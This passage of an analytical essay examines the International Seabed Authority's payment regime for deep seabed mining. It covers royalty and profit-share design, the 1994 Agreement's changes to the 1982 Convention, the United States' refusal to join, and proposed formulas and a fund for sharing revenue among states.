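Section 8 of the annex to the 1994 Agreement replaced the rates, the brackets and the definitions of profit with principles for the Authority to follow when it writes its own rules. Payments must be fair to both the contractor and the Authority. Rates must fall within the range for mining the same or similar minerals on land, so that seabed miners have neither an artificial advantage nor a disadvantage. The system "should not be complicated" or cost much to administer. The Authority is to consider a royalty, or a royalty combined with a profit share.

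Contractors gained on several smaller points. The application fee fell to $250,000 for a contract covering only exploration or only mining. The annual fixed fee is now due only from the start of commercial production, and the Authority may credit it against other payments. If the Authority offers alternative payment systems, the contractor still chooses between them.

The Authority may revise the payments as circumstances change, but a revision applies to an existing contract only if the contractor agrees. If the first miners sign at a low rate and metal prices then triple, the Authority can charge later miners more, but not the first ones. A company investing billions of dollars needs some protection like this, but it also means that a mistake in the opening rate could last for decades.

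The comparison with land is inexact because governments charge royalties on different things. In a briefing note on the payment mechanism, the International Seabed Authority (2022) reported that royalties on land are typically 4% to 6%, charged on measures such as gross sales, net sales or the value of ore at the mine. Some governments also allow deductions for transport and insurance. If nodules worth $400 million become metal worth $1 billion, a 5% royalty brings in $20 million when charged on the nodules and $50 million when charged on the metal.

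A government that owns minerals on land usually taxes the mining company's profit as well as charging a royalty. In the Area, the Authority charges the royalty on behalf of mankind, but any income tax goes to the sponsoring state. A royalty rate that matches those on land could therefore leave mankind with much less than a government would collect from the same mine on land.

### The talks since 2018

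The Authority returned to MIT for a new model when it began to negotiate actual rates. The modellers estimated what a mine would spend and earn each year, then looked for payments that would leave the contractor with an acceptable return, which they took to be roughly 17.5% a year. A modelling report published by the International Seabed Authority (2022) covers an operation of 35 to 45 years. It includes the cost of environmental studies and monitoring, but not the cost of environmental damage.

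The result depends heavily on the return modellers assume investors need, because a higher return leaves less for the royalty. Contractors, who would gain from a low royalty, were closely involved in the wider work on payments. *The Development of a Payment Regime for Deep Sea Mining Activities* (Van Nijen, Van Passel and colleagues, 2019) described how the regime had developed through consultation with interested parties. Kris Van Nijen worked for the Belgian contractor GSR, and one co-author, Michael Lodge, was then the Authority's Secretary-General. A realistic model needs cost data from companies, but this work was less detached than Nyhart's.

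Delegates compared several kinds of royalty. A single fixed rate is the simplest. A two-stage rate stays low while the contractor repays its investors, then rises. A progressive rate moves with metal prices, so the Authority receives more when prices are high without having to inspect the contractor's costs. Delegates also considered combining a royalty with a profit share, as in 1982.

A much-discussed version of the two-stage royalty was 2% for the first five years and 6% afterwards. The example mine would pay $20 million in year 5 and $60 million in year 15. Under the 1982 terms, it would have paid $50 million and $120 million in those years through the production charge alone. The comparison is approximate because the rules for valuing the metal differ, but the new rates would bring in about half as much or less.

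The African Group, the bloc of African member states, objected that such rates undervalued the resource. Under the model, mankind received what was left after the investor's needs were met. An owner selling something irreplaceable would start from what it was worth, and might leave it in the ground if no buyer would pay enough. Companies reply to this sort of argument that nodules are worth nothing until someone pays to lift them, and that a royalty nobody can afford produces no income. Both arguments are sound, but only the African Group's allows that mankind might do better to wait.

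The Group also criticized the model's assumption that the contractor would pay corporate income tax to its sponsoring state. A small state that wants to attract a mining company may agree to charge very little. If two contractors each earn a taxable profit of $200 million a year, and one pays tax at 25% while the other pays none, the second keeps $50 million more each year. Contractors therefore have a reason to look for the sponsor that taxes them least.

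The proposed remedy is an "equalisation measure", a charge that would make up some or all of the difference. The International Seabed Authority's *Equalization Measure Briefing Note* (2023) bases this on the 1994 principles and on the Convention's aim of equal financial treatment for contractors, which the 1994 Agreement left in force. In *Revised contractor response to AG submissions on payment regime* (2023), contractors supported the Group's aim of stopping them from using sponsorship agreements to avoid tax. But they proposed a different levy, based on audited accounts and the rules of the global minimum tax on multinational companies rather than on what they called low-accuracy projections. They also agreed that the royalty rates needed review.

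Equalisation would not necessarily bring the Authority much money. If contractors get credit for tax paid elsewhere, a sponsoring state that charges no tax would be giving the Authority $50 million a year that the state could collect itself. The state's obvious response would be to raise its tax to 25%. Contractors would then compete on equal terms, but the money would go to that state's treasury, not the Authority.

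The Council agreed in principle in March 2026 to introduce an equalisation mechanism, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. At the same session it received an updated fiscal model from the IGF, an intergovernmental forum on mining, which the International Seabed Authority's *31st Session of the Council* lists among the working papers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* reports that delegates also discussed whether the royalty should take account of environmental damage and whether the Authority should share in the profit when a contractor sells its mining rights. A royalty would collect nothing from a company that obtained a contract cheaply and sold it for $500 million before mining any nodules.

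In July the Council was still working through the third version of a consolidated text, and royalties remained under discussion. The mining rules had still not been adopted in October (Mathlouthi, 2026, *The plume carries no flag*), so every rate put forward since 2018 was still a proposal. The delay also has drawbacks for miners. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the chair of the Legal and Technical Commission told the Council in July that many contractors were spending far less than they had planned, which the contractors attributed to the lack of rules.

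### Royalty or profit share?

To check a royalty, the Authority needs to know how much ore came up, how much metal it contained and what the metal was worth. Inspectors can weigh a cargo and test samples, and exchanges publish prices for copper, nickel and cobalt. In the version of the draft rules that the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, has published, the royalty also covers ore that the contractor removes without selling it, so a company could not avoid payment by keeping the nodules for its own refinery.

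A royalty's weakness is that it does not depend on costs. If a mine sells $1 billion of metal and spends $980 million, a 5% royalty would turn its $20 million profit into a $30 million loss, and its owner might close it. And if a new machine halved the cost of mining, the contractor would keep all the savings.

A profit share responds to both situations, but it gives the contractor many more figures to argue about. Suppose the contractor in the example only mines, and sells 3 million tonnes of nodules a year to a refinery that belongs to the same group. If it lowers its price by $50 a tonne, its profit falls from $200 million to $50 million and the refinery's rises by $150 million. The group loses nothing, but the Authority's profit share falls from $73.75 million to $17.5 million. The production charge does not change, because the 1982 formula based it on the market value of the finished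 metals.

The drafters foresaw this practice, which tax lawyers call transfer pricing. Article 13 required companies to use the price that unrelated parties would have agreed, and allowed the Authority to set one if they did not. This is workable for copper, which thousands of companies trade, but nodules had no market and so no price to compare. The Authority would have had to work backwards from the price of the metals, estimating what a refinery should cost and how much profit it should earn. The contractor could then have taken its estimate to arbitration.

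Costs are no easier to establish. If the contractor also refines its nodules, and mining accounts for $1.5 billion of its $3 billion in development costs, half of its net proceeds are attributable to mining. If the contractor persuaded the auditors that $300 million of shared spending belonged to the refinery, that share would fall to 40%. The return on investment would stay at 13.3%, because the profit and costs attributed to mining would fall by the same proportion, but the Authority would receive a fifth less from its share of the profit. The drafters limited this loss by requiring that at least a quarter of net proceeds be attributed to mining for a company producing mainly cobalt, copper and nickel.

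High rates also weaken the incentive to control costs. In the 70% bracket, a contractor that wasted a dollar would lose only 30 cents, before tax. In the second period, the production charge fell from 4% to 2% when the return was below 15%, so a contractor just above 15% could save $20 million by shifting a little income into the following year.

The Authority could handle these problems with good auditors and experienced lawyers, as many governments with oil fields do. But a royalty that rises with published metal prices seems better for such a small body. If the rate went from 6% to 9% when prices rose by 40%, the example mine would pay $126 million instead of $84 million, and nobody would have to examine its costs. The Authority would still miss a windfall from cheaper mining, though a modest profit share could capture part of it.

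An AI windfall would be harder to measure on either basis. A frontier developer can spend most of its revenue on chips and research, so it might report no profit for years while its value soared. The Windfall Clause has this weakness because its brackets also rise with profit. A charge on revenue would be harder to avoid, but it would fall just as heavily on a developer that was losing money. Neither charge would necessarily reach a company that kept its best model to itself and used it to design drugs or trade shares through an affiliate. The seabed drafters could charge for unsold nodules because nodules can be weighed and their metals have a price, but there is no published price for the use of a model that its owner does not sell.

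## How did the industrial states get the terms rewritten?

American negotiators helped design the 1982 payment formula, mostly under presidents before Ronald Reagan. When Reagan took office in January 1981, delegates believed they were a few months from finishing the Convention. He announced a review of the draft in March, and ten months later he sent his delegation back with six objectives for the seabed mining rules. The conference met some of his demands, but not enough of them. On 30 April 1982 the United States forced a vote on a text that most delegations had hoped to adopt by consensus.

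### The American refusal

Reagan (1982), in *Statement on United States Actions Concerning the Conference on the Law of the Sea*, explained why he would not sign the treaty. He thought the mining rules would deter investment, give the United States too little influence and leave future miners without assured access to sites. He also objected to amendments that could bind the country without its approval, to the compulsory sale of private technology, and to the possibility that national liberation movements would receive some of the money. He did not list the royalties and profit shares among his objections. Doug Bandow, who had been a deputy American representative at the conference, called the treaty an "avaricious grab" in a letter held by the Reagan Library.

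Better mining terms might not have changed Reagan's mind. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the treaty, quotes his diary in *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years*. Ten days before his public statement, Reagan wrote that he had decided not to sign even if the mining provisions were taken out. In public, however, he praised most of the Convention, including the rules on navigation and overflight. Later negotiators used his published objections as a list to work from.

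The Convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted no, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982) reported, but Israel objected mainly to the role of liberation movements, and Turkey and Venezuela to the rules on maritime boundaries. The abstentions mattered more for seabed mining. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained, as did the Soviet Union and its allies. France, Japan and Canada voted yes. Reagan pointed out that the states withholding their support produced more than 60% of the world's output and paid more than 60% of contributions to the United Nations.

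### An offer to the pioneers

The conference had tried to keep the miners within the treaty through Resolution II, which it adopted together with the Convention. By 1982 four consortia of Western and Japanese companies, along with state-backed bodies from France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union, had spent heavily on surveys and feared losing their sites to later applicants. The resolution let a "pioneer investor" that had spent at least $30 million before 1983, a tenth of it on a particular site, register an exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres. The investor would have to give up half of that area within eight years. Once the Convention was in force, the investor would have priority over everyone except the Enterprise when the Authority authorised production.

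To register, an investor needed a state that had signed the Convention to vouch for it. India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered their pioneer investors in 1987, and China and an Eastern European group followed in 1991. None of the four consortia registered, even though several of their home governments had signed.

The industrial states lost little by waiting. Under the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), a consortium could get an exploration contract if its sponsoring state certified that it had spent $30 million, the same amount required of the pioneers that had registered years earlier. The contract's terms had to be "no less favourable" than those given to the pioneers.

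### Mining without the Convention

The American threat not to sign the treaty was stronger because the United States had another way to allow seabed mining. In June 1980, before Reagan's election, Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act*, which authorises the government to license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the deep seabed until a treaty takes effect for the United States.

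Congress treated mining, like fishing, as a freedom of the high seas. A fishing boat can keep its catch without its government owning the ocean, and Congress likewise disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed. Developing states replied that the 1970 declaration had removed the nodules from that freedom. Congress acknowledged in the Act that the United States had voted for the declaration, but said the country had expected a treaty to define the common heritage principle before the principle had legal effect.

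An American licence kept other Americans off a mining site, but not German or Japanese companies. Congress therefore let officials designate "reciprocating states", whose licences Americans would respect in return for the same treatment. West Germany passed a mining law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan in 1982 and Italy in 1985. In 1982 the United States, Britain, France and West Germany agreed on a way to settle overlapping claims. In 1984 eight Western and allied states, including Japan, promised not to license mining on one another's sites. That year the United States also issued exploration licences to all four consortia.

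The commission preparing for the Authority's creation declared such claims wholly illegal in 1985. Nobody could be sure how a foreign court would treat a cargo of nodules lifted under an American licence, which made it hard to borrow a billion dollars for a mine. Congress had found that legal uncertainty was likely to discourage investment. But with metal prices low, no company was ready to mine under either system, so the licences cost their holders little and preserved their claims.

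Congress also promised unilaterally to share the proceeds. The Senate Committee on Finance's *Title V of the Deep Seabed Mineral Resources Act* (1979) sets out the tax that Congress enacted the next year. A miner would pay 3.75% of the "imputed value" of its nodules. Congress set that value at 20% of the market value of the metals in them, because mining accounted for about a fifth of the total cost of producing and selling the metal. The effective rate was therefore 0.75% of the metal's value. A mine selling $1 billion of metal a year would have paid $7.5 million, compared with $50 million in its early years under the 1982 production charge.

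The money was to go into a Deep Seabed Revenue Sharing Trust Fund, from which the United States could pay its share under a future treaty. If no treaty was in force for the country by 28 June 1990, Congress could spend the money for any purpose, according to FindLaw's *30 U.S.C. § 1472*. The tax was to end by that date.

The Act also barred commercial mining before 1 January 1988, so the tax could have applied for two and a half years at most. In that time the example mine would have paid about $19 million. Nobody mined, and the tax raised nothing. From the middle of 1990, an American company with a permit would have owed the rest of the world nothing, so its government had even less reason to join the Convention quickly. Congress repealed the tax in August 1997, as CounselStack notes.

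### Why the developing states reopened the deal

The Convention was to come into force a year after its sixtieth ratification, regardless of which states ratified it. By 1990 it had nearly sixty ratifications, and Guyana became the sixtieth state to ratify in November 1993. In July 1994 the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 ratifications, all from developing countries except Iceland's, and Iceland had no seabed mining industry.

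Those members would have had to pay for the Authority themselves and finance the Enterprise's first mine. If that mine cost $1 billion, states that had voted no or abstained in 1982 would have provided more than $300 million of the $500 million in interest-free loans. Those states had not ratified, and neither had France, Japan and Canada. The Authority would also have had few miners to charge. India, China and Russia had pioneer investors but had not ratified, so most of the miners that had accepted Resolution II lacked a sponsor that had ratified. The exception was the Eastern European group, whose sponsors included Cuba, a member.

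Seabed mining had also come to look less profitable. Nickel, the most valuable metal in many nodules, averaged about $13,000 a tonne in 1989 and little more than $5,000 in 1993. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002), private investment had virtually stopped by 1990. The Group of 77, the main alliance of developing states at the United Nations, increasingly accepted that mining was a much poorer prospect than it had seemed in the 1970s, so it had less to lose by making concessions.

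The end of the Cold War changed the argument as well. In the 1970s many governments saw international control of minerals as part of a fairer economic order, and some had nationalised their own mines. By the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, and governments in Africa and Latin America were selling state companies to private investors. It was awkward for them to insist on an international mining enterprise while closing or privatising their own.

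Developing states also had other parts of the Convention to protect, such as the rule giving coastal states control of fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Namibia, whose waters foreign trawlers had plundered before independence, relied on that rule when it declared its zone. Most states, including the United States, already followed the rules on coastal zones and navigation as custom, so the industrial states were getting many of the Convention's benefits without accepting its seabed terms. But custom can change if powerful states stop following it, and that was more likely if they stayed outside the treaty.

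Reopening the text was still hard for governments that had ratified it. In the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994), Kenya's delegate said that the 1982 package had been delicate and that renegotiating one part could upset the rest. But he thought the missing ratifications threatened the balance more than new talks did. Austria's delegate was blunter and called a convention without the major industrial countries "a mere torso".

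### Fifteen rounds of talks

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, invited about thirty governments to informal talks in July 1990. The United States came despite its scepticism. For two years the participants concentrated on identifying what had kept states out, and they settled on nine subjects, among them the costs of membership, the Enterprise, decision-making, technology transfer, production limits and the financial terms. Many matched the objections the Reagan administration had raised in 1981. From 1992 any interested government could attend, and as many as ninety did.

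The delegates kept no official records. A United Nations official, Satya Nandan, circulated unnumbered notes in English that recorded points of agreement and set harder points aside. This let governments test a concession without committing to it. The International Seabed Authority acknowledges that, as a result, no authoritative account exists of how the text came about. Delegates who now argue over what "sound commercial principles" means for the Enterprise have no official drafting history to consult.

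In August 1993 negotiators from eleven countries, including the United States, Germany, Britain, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, produced an anonymous draft that none of their governments had to defend as a national position. It was called the Boat Paper, after the drawing on its cover, and soon became the basis for the remaining talks.

They called the new document an agreement on "implementation" because a formal amendment would have advertised that states were changing a treaty that 60 governments had just ratified. Under the agreement, however, whole paragraphs of the Convention no longer apply, and the agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. States that had already ratified the Convention could sign under a simplified procedure and would be bound after twelve months unless they objected. Any state that ratified the Convention later automatically accepted the new terms. Governments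 could also apply the terms provisionally from November 1994, before their parliaments had voted.

The General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994) records the abstaining states' reasons and the doubts of some that voted in favour. Russia abstained, complaining of uncontrolled costs and unequal treatment between registered pioneers and newcomers. Mexico voted in favour but held back its signature until there were better signs that the industrial states would ratify. Its delegate observed that those states had obtained their changes without guaranteeing that they would join.

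### The terms before and after

The new terms for the Enterprise, technology and payments have appeared above. The table covers the rest, much of which concerns who decides.

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council votes on substance | Two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on the subject; consensus on the most sensitive | Two-thirds, unless a majority in any one chamber is opposed; consensus where the Convention already required it |
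| Rejecting an application that the Legal and Technical Commission supports | Consensus, leaving out the applicant's sponsor | Two-thirds, including a majority in every chamber; otherwise approval follows, normally after 60 days |
| The American seat | A Council seat for the largest consumer of the metals | A Council seat for the largest economy as of November 1994, if it joins |
| The Assembly | "Supreme organ" of the Authority | Acts on the Council's recommendations about money, and can only send them back |
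| Finance Committee | None; the Council was to create a financial body | 15 members, with seats for the five largest contributors until the Authority can pay its own way |
| Production | A ceiling tied to demand for nickel | No ceiling; a ban on most subsidies |
| Review conference | Required 15 years after commercial production began; three-quarters of members could eventually change the system for all | Not required; the Assembly may review the system if the Council recommends it |
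| Land-based producers in developing countries | Compensation or other assistance | A fund fed by contractors' payments and donations, after running costs |

#### Voting in chambers

The Council's 36 members now form chambers for voting. Large consumers of the metals, leading investors in seabed mining, and major exporters each have a four-member chamber. The developing states elected to represent special interests or regions form a larger one.

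Under the 1982 rules, opponents needed 13 votes to block a decision that required a two-thirds majority, or 10 to block one that required three-quarters. Now three states can block a decision if they belong to the same chamber of four, even if the other 33 are in favour. The exporters and the developing states can also use the chamber veto, so it is not limited to the states that would pay. But members of the smallest chambers have the most power each, and two of the three small chambers consist of the states most likely to buy the metals or mine them.

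An applicant needs still fewer supporters. If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only with a majority in every chamber. Two states in a chamber of four can therefore save the plan, because an even split is not a majority. The 1982 rule made rejection even harder, because a single state other than the sponsor could prevent it. However, an approved miner at that time also needed a separate production authorisation, which the Authority could refuse.

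Miners also gained a deadline for the mining rules. If a state whose company intends to mine asks the Council to finish the rules, the Council has two years to do so. After that, it must consider any pending application even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru invoked this clause in 2021.

#### Control of the money

The Finance Committee decides matters of substance by consensus, and the Council and Assembly must take its recommendations into account when they write the rules for sharing revenue. For now, the five largest contributors to the budget have reserved seats on the committee, so each can hold up a recommendation. Those seats lapse once the Authority can meet its running costs from income other than contributions, which has to happen before there is anything to share. But the members can write the sharing rules before then. Even after the reserved seats lapse, consumers and investors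 will each have at least one seat.

A second safeguard, dating from 1982, requires the Council to adopt both sharing rules and amendments to Part XI by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. The negotiators used this rule to address Reagan's complaint about amendments. Three-quarters of the members can still change Part XI for everyone by ratifying an amendment, but the Council must adopt it first, and the United States would have a guaranteed seat there and so a veto. It could also veto payments to liberation movements. These payments were the one item on Reagan's list that the new text left alone, and Article 140 still mentions peoples without self-government.

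#### The nickel ceiling

The production limit had protected mines on land. In the first years of seabed mining, contractors together could produce no more nickel than the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. Suppose demand started at 700,000 tonnes a year and grew by 3% annually. The limit in the first year of mining would have been about 126,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had 38,000 tonnes reserved, so about 88,000 would have been left for everyone else. A typical mine might yield 35,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year, so that would have been enough for two other full-sized mines and part of a third. A company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a site and then wait years for permission to mine it.

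Negotiators replaced the ceiling with a ban on subsidies beyond those that world trade rules allow, and made accepting a banned subsidy a fundamental breach of a mining contract. This protects mines on land from subsidized competitors, but not from seabed mines that are cheaper without subsidies. Cuba, a nickel exporter, voted for the Agreement but complained that it had lost some of its protection. The new assistance fund offers little help in the early years, because the Authority covers its running costs first and members don't have to contribute to the fund from their budgets.

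### Who joined

The negotiators avoided the earlier mistake of letting any sixty states bring a treaty into force. The 1994 Agreement needed 40 members, including at least seven of the states with pioneer investors or companies in the four consortia, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. It met this test in June 1996 and came into force the next month. Iran's delegate had worried that five was too few and that major powers might still stay away, but most joined: Germany and Australia in 1994, Italy in 1995, France, Japan, China and the Netherlands in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), the official treaty record, lists 151 parties.

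The United States gained most of what it asked for but is not one of them. It signed the Agreement in July 1994 and was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998. President Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate, which must approve them by a two-thirds majority before the country can join. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. The 1980 US mining law remains in force, and American officials are using it again.

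### Robbery or rescue?

There is a good case that the states that would have to pay stripped the promise of its content. Industrial states had objected to the technology clause, the production ceiling, the voting rules, the review conference and the cost of the Enterprise, and the 1994 Agreement removed or changed all of them. In return, these states did not bind themselves to ratify. Iran voted yes, but argued that a working Enterprise was the main way to put the common heritage into effect, and that the Enterprise could hardly compete without money or a production quota. The common heritage principle survived because the Convention protects it from amendment, but the original payment system did not, as Willaert (2023) notes in *Sharing is Caring*.

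The opposite case starts from what the developing states had in 1993, which was a claim to loans that the richest countries had not promised, technology from companies whose governments had not joined the Convention, and royalties on mines that nobody was building. The Western states had their own licences outside the Convention and a list of one another's sites. Giving up the unfunded terms brought most of the Western states under an international authority, with a ban on national claims, a system of reserved areas and a duty to share any revenue. Charles Cooper, a consultant to the Authority, takes a similar view in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, describing the changes as commercial and institutional and the principle as expressly preserved.

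The second case is stronger for some clauses than for others. Dropping the nickel ceiling took little from humanity as a whole, because the ceiling served exporters, some of them rich countries like Canada, and more mines would have meant more royalties. The members' duty to finance the Enterprise was probably unenforceable. But mining could have been made commercially workable without a veto for three states or reserved seats for large contributors. Those clauses moved control over future revenue towards the states that would have to pay it. The case is also doubtful for the payment schedule. Reagan had not listed it among his objections, and negotiators could have lowered the rates. Instead they deleted them, which left the amount to later talks in which each of these vetoes applies.

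Both accounts depend on the fact that a treaty's terms remain open to revision as long as its members need states that have not joined. In 1982 the developing states had enough votes to write the text they wanted, but they still needed the industrial states' money and mining ships. The industrial states gained leverage as they waited, because the treaty's approaching entry into force would have left its members with an Authority they could not afford.

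Once a state has joined, it has to get every other member of the Council to accept an amendment if it wants better terms. Since 1994, the members have not reopened Part XI to attract the United States, still the largest economy outside the treaty. They may have had nothing left to offer it. But by the late 1990s they could also manage without it, because they had contributors to pay for the Authority and contractors exploring the seabed.

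A rule that counts ratifications regardless of which countries they come from, as the 1982 Convention's did, can therefore bring a promise into force even if no country able to keep it has ratified. Requiring the main payers to ratify first avoids this, but it lets them delay the treaty or bargain down its terms before it begins. If they do, a poor country at least learns what the promise is worth before giving up anything in return.

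## What has humanity received since 1994?

By late 2026, after thirty-two years, the Authority had not distributed any money from mining because nobody had opened a commercial mine in the Area. Member states had received some training and scientific data, and had paid most of the Authority's bills.

| Item | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exploration contracts | 31 |
| Mining contracts | None |
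| Commercial production | None |
| Royalties or profit shares | None |
| Fees from contractors | A few million dollars a year at most, spent on administration |
| Contributions from member states | $144 million charged between 1998 and 2020 |
| Training | About 60 places a year, if contractors meet the recommended minimum |
| Scientific data | A public database of environmental data since 2019 |
| Money shared under Article 140 | None |

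An applicant for an exploration contract now pays $500,000 towards processing the application. Each contractor also pays an annual charge in the tens of thousands of dollars, so all 31 contracts bring in no more than about $3 million a year. The number of contracts comes from *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study by Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet that Greenpeace International commissioned and published in February 2026.

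That has never been enough to run the Authority. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (Technical Study 31) puts the contributions charged to members from 1998 to 2020 at $144 million, or a little over $6 million a year. Six members had never paid anything. Governments have so far received no income from the common heritage.

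Contractors must train people from developing countries, for instance by taking a young geologist on a survey cruise. The Legal and Technical Commission recommends at least ten trainees per contract every five years, or 62 a year for 31 contracts. Even if each place were worth $50,000, the total would be only about $3 million a year. Contractors also give the Authority their survey data. The environmental data are public, but the data on metal content, which would help a rival miner, stay confidential.

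The International Seabed Authority has come closest to sharing seabed money through an endowment fund for marine research, which it set up in 2006 with fees from the pioneer investors. The fund's capital was under $3 million, and only the interest was available for grants. The Authority accepts that other, non-monetary benefits have no fixed limit and cannot all be quantified, which makes it hard to tell whether it has delivered enough.

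### Two sets of unfinished rules

The Council again failed to adopt the mining regulations in July 2026, and negotiations will continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) reports that the Legal and Technical Commission pointed to large gaps in the science needed to set environmental limits. At the same session, the Council extended the exploration contract that Nauru Ocean Resources had held since 2011.

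The rules for sharing the money are further behind. The Convention's negotiators gave little attention to the details. According to the International Seabed Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*, the Finance Committee did not take up the subject until 2018, when the only official study was a United Nations report from 1971. The committee produced its first draft framework in 2024.

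The legal scholars Aline Jaeckel and Erik van Doorn argue that the Authority cannot lawfully approve a mine until it has adopted sharing rules. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*, an article on the trade site Mining.com, summarises their argument that states cannot judge whether a mine would meet the requirements of Article 140 before they know who will receive what. The Council can apply mining regulations provisionally while the Assembly considers them, but it can only recommend sharing rules, which have no effect until the Assembly approves them.

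Mining companies and some states reply that adopting the mining regulations would be enough for commercial work to begin. The two-year clause that Nauru invoked gives them some support, because it lets an application go to the Council before the mining regulations are finished and does not mention sharing rules. If a mine could go ahead without rules on mining, it would be strange to block it for lack of rules on dividing its royalties. Those royalties would also be several years away, because a contractor has to build the mine first.

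The Convention does not expressly say which rules must come first, so the legal question is open. But there is a strong practical reason to settle the sharing rules early, because the Council can recommend them only by consensus. Before mining starts, states that want to mine have a reason to compromise, particularly if Jaeckel and van Doorn are right. Once their companies are producing metal, any of those states on the Council could block the sharing rules without hurting its own miners, and the royalties would stay in the Authority's accounts.

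The same order poses a danger to miners, because opponents of mining could block it indefinitely by refusing to agree on sharing. About 40 countries supported a moratorium by December 2025. A study for the Umweltbundesamt (2025) proposes a stricter condition, under which mining would be allowed only if its expected benefits to humanity exceeded the losses.

### Formulas for dividing the money

The Finance Committee has considered three formulas, as the International Seabed Authority (2023) records. They come from the economist Dale Squires of the University of California, San Diego, who wrote most of Technical Study 31 with Michael Lodge, then the Authority's Secretary-General. Each formula uses a country's share of the members' total population and a weight that rises as its average income falls:

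weight = (average income of all members ÷ the country's average income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how much priority poorer countries get. If it is 0, income makes no difference. At 1, a dollar for a country with half the average income counts twice as much as a dollar for a country with average income, and at 2 it counts four times as much. Squires and Lodge wanted a value that governments had already accepted in another setting, so they studied how steeply contributions to the United Nations budget rise with national income. Their main results use a value of 1.

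The "original" formula multiplies the population share by the weight. The geometric mean formula takes the square root of that product. The remaining formula is the original with a minimum and a maximum payment for each state. All three formulas then scale the results so that the shares add up to 100%.

The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, has roughly 110 million people with an average income of roughly $600 a year, and Fiji has roughly 930,000 people with an average income of roughly $6,000. If the members together have 7.2 billion people and an average income of $12,000, Congo has 1.5% of the population and a weight of 20, and Fiji has 0.013% and a weight of 2. Multiplying each country's percentage by its weight gives 30 for Congo and 0.026 for Fiji, and the square roots are about 5.5 and 0.16. The table shows how the two countries would split $10 million if they were the only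 recipients.

| Method | Congo | Fiji | Per person in Congo | Per person in Fiji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for each state | $5 million | $5 million | 5 cents | $5.38 |
| Equal shares for each person | $9.92 million | $84,000 | 9 cents | 9 cents |
| Original formula | $9.99 million | $9,000 | 9 cents | 1 cent |
| Geometric mean | $9.71 million | $286,000 | 9 cents | 31 cents |

The geometric mean helps small countries far more than it hurts large ones. Fiji's payment is more than thirty times as large as under the original formula, while Congo loses less than 3%. But Fiji also receives more than three times as much per person as Congo, where people are ten times poorer. Squires and Lodge recommended the geometric mean because it scored best on their measures of inequality and social welfare. The choice of formula depends partly on whether "equitable" refers to people or to states.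 A government with fewer than a million people may reasonably say that it needs a minimum sum to do anything useful, but a formula based on human need would not favour its citizens this much.

In a 2025 report to the Finance Committee, Squires proposed combining population with two additional measures in another geometric mean. The first, the United Nations' Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, measures a country's exposure to shocks such as storms and falling export prices. The second, inequality of opportunity, is the part of a country's income gap that results from circumstances it cannot control. These additions respond to real differences between countries, but delegates also have more to dispute, since they have to agree on which circumstances count.

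Before applying any formula, the Authority has to decide how much money is left after its running costs and the assistance fund for land-based producers. The size of that fund is undecided, and the Economic Planning Commission, which is meant to advise on it, still does not operate. Technical Study 31 raises the possibility of repaying members' past contributions, so that states joining late would not benefit from an institution that others had paid for. Repayment would be fair to early members, but contributions follow the United Nations scale, so most of the first money would go to rich countries.

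### A fund instead of cash

Many countries would receive too little in the early years to pay for anything substantial. The 1971 United Nations report suggested spending the first proceeds on a few programmes instead of dividing them among every government. In 2021 consultants developed this idea for the Authority as a "Seabed Sustainability Fund", now called the Common Heritage Fund. It would pay for shared goods such as deep-sea research, training and conservation.

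Consultants to the International Seabed Authority gave other reasons for preferring projects to cash. A government might not spend a cash payment on its people, and no single government has much reason to pay for knowledge that everyone can use. A fund could also invest part of the money, so that people born after the nodules were gone would still benefit. But choosing and supervising projects costs money.

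In July 2025 the Assembly asked the Secretariat to develop the fund as one possible way to share revenue. In the report that followed, Cooper proposed two grant programmes. One would pay for regional training and research centres. The other would use a version of the geometric mean formula to set a maximum sum for each country, but a government would receive money only after submitting an acceptable proposal. Cooper would set aside a fifth of this second programme for exceptionally promising projects and offer applicants up to $15,000 to help prepare their proposals.

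The countries with the greatest need often have the fewest officials and scientists to write proposals. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that the fund would turn states from owners into applicants, and the preparation grants only partly address this objection. They also worry that spending on seabed data and technical training would help the mining industry. Cooper would not let the fund pay for work that contractors are obliged to do. African states have likewise insisted that contractors, not humanity, should pay to repair environmental damage.

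A fund could still be the better choice while revenue is small. Ten million dollars divided equally among 171 member states would give each about $58,000, less than the cost of many research cruises. But a fund commits the Authority to less than a formula does. If a formula entitled Congo to 2% of the money, Congo could check whether the Authority had paid, whereas it would find it much harder to challenge the Authority for rejecting a proposal it had only promised to consider.

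### What would six mines bring in?

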